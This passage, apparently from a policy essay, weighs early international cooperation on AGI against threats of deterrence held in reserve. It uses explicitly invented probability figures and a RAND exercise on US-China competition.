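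Starting with cooperation works best if governments see the danger as shared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider international regulation far from unrealistic if the leading countries come to understand the risks of a race. The new US-China dialogue and incident channel are modest signs that the two governments can talk, but neither has accepted a limit on its frontier development. Starting with cooperation is best only if AGI is far enough away for trust and verification to develop, and the parties can agree on enforcement before one of them is tempted to break away.

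### Threats held in reserve

A government could also cooperate now and keep deterrence for an emergency in which catastrophe or domination looks imminent, which is when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence most deserves consideration.

Suppose cooperation continues undisturbed for three years, with the same invented numbers as before, and an emergency threat then gains one more year at a 5% risk of war. The chance of a good outcome is about 65%, compared with 58% if the government never makes the threat. Threatening from the start could raise it to 74%, but waiting is better if early threats would slow cooperation by more than about 28%. If the emergency threat fails, adding the risk of war but no extra time, the chance falls to 55%. The threat would therefore have to work at least 29% of the time to be worth making.

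Waiting to make a threat preserves cooperation only if the preparations do not provoke the rival. Sabotage would require access to the rival's networks beforehand, and if the rival discovered that access, it could damage trust as much as an open threat. Plans to cut off chip supplies, or an off-switch both sides had agreed to, would be easier to keep in reserve without hostile intrusions.

Officials would also have to recognise the emergency. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what to do if China reached AGI before an American firm. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its developer a lasting advantage. Their opinions on whether it did affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind China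 than about threats to humanity were more inclined to act against Chinese progress.

Officials who see the same evidence could thus disagree about whether the emergency has begun, and some could mistake losing a commercial lead for losing their country's independence. Both would be less likely if officials had settled in advance what evidence would justify a threat, how independent experts would check it, and what the rival could do to make the threat unnecessary. Holding deterrence in reserve is the best choice if such evidence would appear in time to act, a late threat could still stop the project, and the government could prepare to make that threat without driving its rival away from cooperation.
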